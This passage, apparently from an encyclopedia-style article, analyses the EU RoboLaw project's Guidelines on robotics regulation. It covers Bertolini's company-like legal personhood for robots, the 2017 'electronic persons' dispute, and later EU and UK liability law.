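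In a 2014 article for Robohub, Bertolini rejected the separate idea that a robot could *deserve* to be a legal person. In his view, a robot that performs complex tasks and makes decisions without supervision is still an object. The law would have to treat it as a being with rights and duties only if it had what the philosophers Gutman, Rathgeber and Syed call "strong autonomy", the ability to decide for itself and set its own goals. He regarded such a machine as science fiction, and added that nobody should want one, because people build robots to do what people decide.

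That last point is a good reason not to build a robot with strong autonomy, but it leaves open what the law should do if somebody built one anyway. Bertolini's own criterion suggests that such a robot would have a claim to legal status.

Marini was more open to legal personhood for robots in 2015. He thought that the unpredictable behaviour of "cognitive" robots could lead to their recognition as legal persons. He cited an experiment at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in which a Nao robot solved a logic puzzle designed to test self-awareness. The experiment proves little by Bertolini's standard, because the researchers had set the robot's goal.

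### The robot as a company

In the Parliament paper, Bertolini suggests that the law could in some cases treat a care robot as a separate entity, as it treats a company, "for the purpose of shielding the humans behind the robot". His proposal does not depend on the robot's nature.

Somebody would first provide the robot with capital. The robot could then perform its tasks, take on obligations and pay for any harm out of its own funds, so the person who supplied the capital would ultimately bear the loss. If users paid the robot a fee, part of it could go to the owner as a dividend and the rest to paying for damage. Dividing the robot into shares would make it easier to sell and would determine who receives its income. The robot could also enter into transactions it was expressly authorised to make, such as a sale. Bertolini remarks that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

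An invented example shows how far that remark applies. A care robot with €50,000 of capital knocks somebody over and causes €80,000 of harm. The example assumes that the robot is liable for the full amount, or that its owner is if the robot is not a legal person. It also assumes that any insurance covers the whole loss and that the owner supplied the capital.

| | Victim receives | Owner loses | Insurer pays | Victim's remaining loss |
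|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is a legal person, no insurance | €50,000 | €50,000 | €0 | €30,000 |
| Robot is a legal person, with insurance | €80,000 | €0, apart from premiums | €80,000 | €0 |
| Robot is property, owner has no insurance | €80,000 if the owner can pay | Up to €80,000 | €0 | Depends on the owner's wealth |
| Robot is property, owner has insurance | €80,000 | €0, apart from premiums | €80,000 | €0 |

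Legal personhood makes no difference to the victim or the owner if the robot is insured, but without insurance it shifts €30,000 of the loss from a solvent owner to the victim. The robot could keep working to pay off the debt, but if it set aside €4,000 a year from its fees, the victim would wait seven and a half years to be paid in full. Under a cheaper policy that covered only losses above €50,000, the insurer would pay €30,000 and the owner would lose the capital.

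The outcome therefore depends on how much capital or insurance the law requires. Bertolini says only that the resources must be sufficient. Owners have an interest in providing as little as possible, and a legal minimum high enough to cover serious injuries would tie up a lot of money in every robot. Insurance is cheaper because it spreads the risk over many owners.

Personhood might still help several investors own a robot together, or let a robot trade within fixed limits. But a limited company can already own a robot, issue shares and authorise transactions that software carries out. The proposal would be worthwhile only if registering each robot were simpler than forming a company, and Bertolini does not compare the two.

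### Whose proposal was it?

Later writers often credit this idea to RoboLaw as a whole, but the evidence that it comes from the Guidelines is indirect. Bertolini's Robohub article lists company-like personhood for robot companions among considerations "drawn by the guidelines". Aprea also attributes it to the Guidelines, though her account closely follows the order and examples of the Parliament paper. But the project's final report summarises the Guidelines' chapter on care robots without mentioning personhood. The Parliament paper cites specific pages of the Guidelines for its other proposals on surgery and care, but for this one it cites only a legal dictionary. The proposal is certainly Bertolini's, and it is safer to credit it to him and the Parliament paper than to the project's other teams.

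### The dispute over "electronic persons"

The idea of robots as legal persons reached a much wider public through the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a non-binding resolution of 16 February 2017. Paragraph 59 asked the Commission to consider several solutions to the problem of liability, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a specific legal status under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein*, a commentary for technology lawyers, reported that Parliament had urged the Commission to ensure that robots received this status, although the resolution only asked the Commission to consider it.

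In April 2017, Bertolini defended the clause in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics*. He read it as a purely functional tool for registering, insuring and managing some devices, in the way that company law manages businesses. In 2014 he had proposed such a tool for care robots, but he now had mainly software without a body in mind.

His reading fits the clause's purpose of compensating victims but not its criterion, since Parliament reserved the status for the most sophisticated and autonomous robots. On a functional view, sophistication should not matter. Tying personhood to a technical trait encouraged readers to think that robots would qualify for it by becoming more like people.

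Before the vote, a study by the European Parliament's own Policy Department C on the draft resolution argued against making robots liable legal persons. In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter asking the Commission to reject the idea. They argued that it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that no existing legal model would fit.

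Some of their objections apply only to personhood based on a robot's nature. They warned in the letter that a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, that would conflict with the rights of humans. Under Bertolini's version of personhood, a robot would have none of these rights, just as a company cannot vote or marry. Their complaint about exaggerated abilities also does not apply to his version, although it is a fair criticism of Parliament's wording.

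The letter's argument against the company model does apply to Bertolini, though it is too strong. The signatories wrote that a company needs human beings to represent and direct it, and that a robot has none. Bertolini's robot has an owner, who supplies the capital and collects the dividends. But he never answers the survey's question of who would represent the robot in court, or says who would agree a settlement or close it down when its money runs out. The signatories also rejected a trust, in which a trustee manages property for somebody else's benefit, because it would be complicated and still depend on a human trustee.

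Limited liability is a more serious difficulty for the company model. If a robot's liability is limited to its capital, the people who design, own and profit from it have less reason to prevent accidents. Company law accepts this risk to encourage investment, and Bertolini could make the same argument for care robots. But unlike a bank that lends to a company, a person whom a robot injures at home has usually not chosen to deal with a thinly funded entity. Many victims will also be old or disabled, and so need more protection than most people.

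The Commission did not take up the clause. Its strategy on artificial intelligence, published later in April 2018, did not mention electronic personhood. In October 2020 Parliament reversed its position, stating in a resolution on civil liability for AI that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

Bertolini and Episcopo, in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* (2022), criticised that rejection as too sweeping. They agree that nothing in the nature of current robots and AI systems requires the law to treat them as subjects. They also reject proposals for a new category between persons and things, because an entity either can or cannot hold rights in a given legal relationship. A company can hold rights in one relationship and be the object of other people's rights in another, for instance when shareholders sell it. They therefore argue that a narrow form of personhood may still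 be useful for particular kinds of machine, mainly to separate a set of assets from those of the humans involved or to tax them differently.

The two justifications for personhood have different consequences. If a robot is a person because of what it is, it should also receive rights that protect its own interests. If personhood is only an accounting device, legislators can limit it to a few functions and withdraw it when it stops being useful. Bertolini and Episcopo are right that Parliament's reasons for rejecting personhood based on a robot's nature do not rule out personhood as an accounting device. But they still have to identify a kind of robot for which personhood works better than compulsory insurance, and the care robot of 2014 was not a convincing candidate. People may also find it hard to keep the two justifications separate when the "person" is a machine that talks to them every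 day.

Even if such a case emerged, the EU might not be able to act on it, since member states decide who counts as a person under national law. According to *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025), an article in the Italian *BioLaw Journal*, social and technological change has made the concept of legal personality more nuanced, but even the most advanced AI still has no special status in law.

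## Reception and later law

### Presentations to the EU institutions

RoboLaw submitted the Guidelines as a project deliverable to the European Commission, which had paid for most of the project. RoboLaw had planned from the start to produce regulatory recommendations for the Commission, according to its CORDIS entry. The public presentation took place in the European Parliament.

After the May 2014 elections, the new Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee held a workshop on 24 September to brief members on its past work and on legal questions they could expect before 2019. Robotics was one of five topics. Heusel and colleagues wrote the afternoon's other papers, which came from bodies such as the Academy of European Law and Cambridge's centre for intellectual property law. On robotics, members received the Parliament paper, whose executive summary gave three reasons to act early: some robots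 might arrive sooner than expected, current policy choices could narrow later ones, and other countries were already acting.

Bertolini returned to the committee for a public hearing on 21 April 2016. He spoke about liability models and risk management, according to *Dr. Bertolini's presentation on the Regulation of Robotics at the JURI Committee* (2016), a notice from the Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School, a course he directed. The timing was better than in 2014 because the committee's draft report on robotics appeared less than six weeks later.

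### Press coverage

The Economist described the problem as how to protect legal and ethical norms without hampering innovation. In the extract that Robohub published, the magazine says the Guidelines warn against "excessively restrictive" legislation and recommend a "functional perspective". Both phrases appear in the executive summary of the Parliament paper, so the magazine may have been describing that shorter paper and calling it the Guidelines.

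Live Science's *Robot Laws* opened with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics and misleadingly presented the Guidelines as similar principles for robot behaviour. The recommendations concern the people who make, sell and use robots. The article also called the consortium "Italian", which leaves out its Dutch, British and German partners. Its summary of the four chapters is better, and includes the recommendations that care robots should not replace traditional care and that users should, if possible, be able to adjust how much control they have over the machine.

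In France, the technology lawyer Alain Bensoussan wrote about the Guidelines for the magazine *Planète Robots*. He stressed company-like legal status for robots in limited cases and a new international body to regulate them. He also asked whether the law needs a category between human and machine for people with robotic prostheses. This emphasis made the project sound more radical than it was, since most of its proposals concern insurance, training and technical standards. The magazine illustrated the article with an Apple Watch and wrote in the caption that connected objects should be subject to the same laws as robots, although RoboLaw had argued that even robots should not all be treated alike.

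### Two summaries by the project's members

Palmerini, Bertolini and other project members summed up their findings in *RoboLaw: Towards a European framework for robotics regulation* (2016), published in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. They argue that the EU should take an active part in regulating technology so that EU values and principles shape its development. They also ask whether robotics deserves special regulation, discuss the direct and indirect role of ethics in regulating technology, and consider how liability law could favour socially relevant robots.

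A useful test of the 2014 proposals is whether the findings on liability and ethics also apply to other technologies. If a robotic hand should have more lenient liability rules because it helps disabled people, the same might be true of an advanced wheelchair or a new medicine, in which case the justification would have little to do with robots.

The second summary, by Leenes and colleagues, appeared in March 2017, five weeks after Parliament adopted its resolution on robotics. It sets out four dilemmas and links each to one of the ways of influencing behaviour that the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig identified: law, the market, social norms and technology.

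A rule written for one technology soon goes out of date, but a technology-neutral rule may leave people unsure what it requires. The 1993 medical devices directive, for example, covered surgical robots as well as scissors and scalpels. Leenes and colleagues favour requirements for surgeons. They are cautious about the American lawsuits over training, since patients in the United States file many medical claims and a Washington State jury had found that Intuitive Surgical did not fail to prepare a surgeon whose patient died. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial in February 2017 because the jury had received no instruction on the company's duty to warn the hospital.

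Neutral wording does not help when a technology does not fit the law's basic categories. Neil Harbisson, who sees no colour, has an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into sound. It is both therapy and enhancement, because it compensates for his condition but also lets him perceive colours that no human eye can see. It is also hard to say whether the antenna is an object or part of his body. The Guidelines proposed giving installed prostheses the same constitutional protection as the body. Under this proposal, an office could not make the wearer remove or switch off the device, except perhaps for safety, and the limits on searching a person's body would also apply to the device and its recordings.

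Leenes and colleagues also warn about how people describe enhancement. Calling it a slippery slope makes avoiding it the obvious policy, while calling it a lifestyle choice makes regulation seem unnecessary. The Guidelines recommend public debate on enhancement, and this analysis shows how the choice of words could settle that debate in advance.

The market dilemma is how to encourage innovation without exposing people to unreasonable risks. The article supports the Guidelines' criticism of product liability with some of the evidence it lacked, citing research by Polinsky and Shavell that found no measurable effect of product liability on safety in the United States. It also notes that people in many EU countries rarely sue under the product liability directive, and suggests that other rules may protect consumers better. But rare lawsuits also give producers less to fear, which weakens the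 argument that liability delays new technology. The article itself mentions further evidence against that argument. In October 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, and the heads of other carmakers followed.

The Guidelines examine whether a robot is ethically acceptable. Leenes and colleagues also ask whether governments should follow public attitudes to robots or try to make robots more acceptable, as governments did with seat belts. Many people feel threatened by the idea of robots replacing nurses or drivers, while a government may want automation because it is safer or more efficient. Leenes and colleagues offer weak evidence about existing attitudes. They rely heavily on films and novels, and attribute Japan's enthusiasm for robots to the Shinto belief that objects have spirits.

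The dilemma for technology is between effectiveness and legitimacy. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit enforces the law better than police can. But it prevents a driver from speeding to a hospital, and its engineers have made a decision that a legislature might have made differently. This extends Palmerini's doubts about private standard-setters to the design of the machine. The article recommends addressing all four dilemmas through European rights and values, responsible research and innovation, "smart regulation" and soft law.

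### Scholarly criticism

Marini (2015) ranked the project's conclusions among the first and most significant results of the debate on robots and law. A later article, *Regulating Robotics in Europe: A Perplexed View*, discusses RoboLaw in connection with the critique of "robotic exceptionalism", the belief that robots differ so much from other technologies that they need their own law. It considers alternatives including filling particular gaps in existing law, rules that apply across technologies, and rules for each sector.

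RoboLaw's members had a good answer to the broad version of this charge, since they had rejected a general law of robots. Leenes and colleagues add that a robot's social desirability can be a reason to change liability rules, but its autonomy is not. This answer works less well for the specific proposals. Bertolini would protect the maker of a certified robotic hand from lawsuits but leave the maker of a simple mechanical hand under ordinary product liability, although both help people with the same disability. He could reply that a robotic hand's behavior is harder to predict, but he holds that a technical difference of this kind should not justify special rules by itself.

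EPINET, a separate EU-funded project, studied how experts assess new technologies. In *Making autonomy in robotics and law*, the project's policy recommendations, Rommetveit, Strand and colleagues compare RoboLaw favourably with a proposed green paper from euRobotics, a network of robotics companies and researchers. They judged that RoboLaw gave more weight to people, democracy and human rights. The euRobotics paper aimed to stop ethical and legal issues "becoming barriers" to robots.

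Rommetveit and colleagues also warn that lawyers who depend on roboticists for their knowledge of the technology may base laws on enticing visions instead of practical problems. Their criticism is general, but it partly applies to RoboLaw, because the project relied on its own engineers to explain the four machines. RoboLaw also consulted outsiders, but Rommetveit and colleagues would go further and give citizens and users a part in setting technical standards. This would also make Bertolini's plan to base liability on those standards easier to defend.

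Bertolini expected objections, and told Robohub in October 2014 that even the solutions people rejected would give them a starting point for debating precisely defined problems. This is a fair defence of the method, because a concrete proposal such as the prosthesis fund is much easier to test than a general principle.

### Influence on the 2017 resolution

Mady Delvaux-Stehres, the Luxembourg politician who drafted the resolution that Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017, gave the clearest evidence of RoboLaw's influence. In an interview with Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, she said that the project's results "laid the cornerstone of our work". She had learned of RoboLaw at a workshop in autumn 2014 and thought it would be a shame not to respond to the project.

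On 20 January 2015, the committee decided to set up a working group on robotics, according to the European Parliament's May 2016 draft report. The Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016) credits Bertolini's 2014 appearance with triggering the debate that led to this group. This account comes from his own course, but it fits the dates and what Delvaux-Stehres said. Parliament also titled its video about the resolution "RoboLaw: Regulating robotics". The video includes interviews with Delvaux-Stehres, Bertolini and Palmerini, according to the Summer School's *Watch "RoboLaw* (2017).

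The European Parliament resolution also shares some wording with RoboLaw material. Both the resolution and RoboLaw's final report on CORDIS state that robots cannot be liable for "acts or omissions that cause damage to third parties". In passages on intellectual property, both state that there are "no legal provisions that specifically apply to robotics". Paragraph 55 of the resolution describes a "risk management" approach that would hold liable the person best able to minimise risks, negligent or not. The Sant'Anna School's *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation* uses almost the same words for a proposal that Bertolini was about to put to the committee.

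None of these passages comes from the Guidelines' recommendations. The first two summarise RoboLaw's survey of existing law, and the third is a later proposal by Bertolini. The evidence therefore shows that the project and its members influenced Parliament, but it does not show that Parliament adopted particular recommendations from the Guidelines. For those, there are only similarities and differences:

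| Subject | Position in 2014 | Resolution of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Guidelines: no general definition of "robot" | Common EU definitions, based on traits such as autonomy and adaptation |
| Insurance | Both texts: compulsory insurance for driverless cars | Compulsory insurance as an option for specific kinds of robot |
| Funds | Parliament paper: a no-fault fund for prostheses | A fund for uninsured damage, either for all smart robots or for each kind |
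| Limits on liability | Parliament paper: exemptions for some certified products | No limit on compensation for injury solely because a robot caused it |
| Sector rules | Guidelines: four separate chapters | Separate passages on vehicles, drones, care robots, medical robots and enhancement |

Parliament's text matches RoboLaw most closely in the sector rules. Parliament asked for minimum professional requirements for surgeons who use robots, insisted that care still needs human contact, and cited Article 4 of the UN disability convention on access to assistive technology. Bertolini had proposed a black box for care robots, and Parliament extended this to all advanced robots. It also covered drones, which RoboLaw had left out.

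Parliament differed most from the Guidelines in its reasoning, which departed from their functional approach. It argued that the more autonomous robots become, the less they are like simple tools, and that this calls ordinary liability rules into question. It also wanted a trainer's responsibility to increase with the robot's autonomy and capacity to learn.

Parliament's position on limiting compensation was less consistent. In paragraph 52, it rejected limits based solely on the fact that a robot caused the injury, but in paragraph 59 it asked the Commission to consider limited liability for manufacturers and others who pay into a fund. Bertolini could reply that his exemptions depended on certification and social value, not on a robot's involvement, but the result for an injured person would be the same.

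Bertolini welcomed the resolution in an April 2017 article for Robohub. He accepted that the law needed a broad definition of "robot", including software without a body, with narrower definitions for particular classes, although in 2014 he had seen no purpose in a general definition. He also supported a European robotics agency to set technical standards, because existing bodies took too long.

### Product liability since 2024

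The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It contradicts the Parliament paper's proposal to exempt the makers of certified cars and prostheses, because it keeps producers liable without fault and bars national law from limiting or excluding that liability towards an injured person. The Directive also removes the optional cap on a producer's total liability and the €500 threshold for property damage, so the wearer of a faulty prosthetic hand could, in principle, claim for minor damage it causes to their property.

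The Directive addresses the problem of proof that Bertolini identified with care robots, though it does not require black boxes. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. If the producer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This access to evidence is narrower than the right to a surgical robot's data that Bertolini recommended, because the claimant has to sue first. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

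The Directive keeps the development risk defence, though member states may restrict it in some circumstances. Bertolini feared that this defence would protect producers of care robots. But if an update or the lack of a necessary safety update caused the defect, a producer that still controls the robot's software can no longer escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, prove that a person's fault had influenced what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The proposal would not have created the single negligence standard for surgeons that Bertolini wanted. National law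 still governs that question, so the 2014 recommendation has not taken effect.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 departs from the Guidelines' case-by-case method because it is a general law covering many sectors. Its scope also depends on a technical trait, since it defines an AI system partly by its operation with some degree of autonomy. A surgical robot that contains no AI and only follows the surgeon's movements therefore falls outside the Act, although it raises the training problem that the Guidelines considered urgent. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to competent, trained people, but it creates no European certificate for surgeons.

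Once a system falls under the Act, however, most of its obligations depend on its use and how much harm it could cause, which is close to the functional approach. The Act leaves most requirements for driverless cars to vehicle law, as a case-by-case method would. If a company follows the official European technical standards, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. But unlike Bertolini's exemptions, the Act does not protect a compliant company from lawsuits. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, a requirement that resembles his black box for care robots.

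### Britain's insurance law for automated vehicles

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is close to what Schellekens recommended for driverless cars. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, who do not first have to prove a defect in the vehicle. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

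The insurer must also pay if the injured person is the one who insured the car. This fills the gap Schellekens found in third-party insurance for injured vehicle holders. But the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let it drive itself when this was not appropriate. A policy can also exclude or limit payment to an insured person who failed to install a software update that they knew, or ought to have known, was critical for safety.

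The Act contradicts Bertolini's proposal to exempt manufacturers of certified vehicles, because insurers can still bring claims against those manufacturers. The British Parliament kept the manufacturer's incentive to build safe cars and accepted the risk of a chilling effect. But a national law cannot provide the EU-wide solution that both Schellekens and Bertolini wanted.
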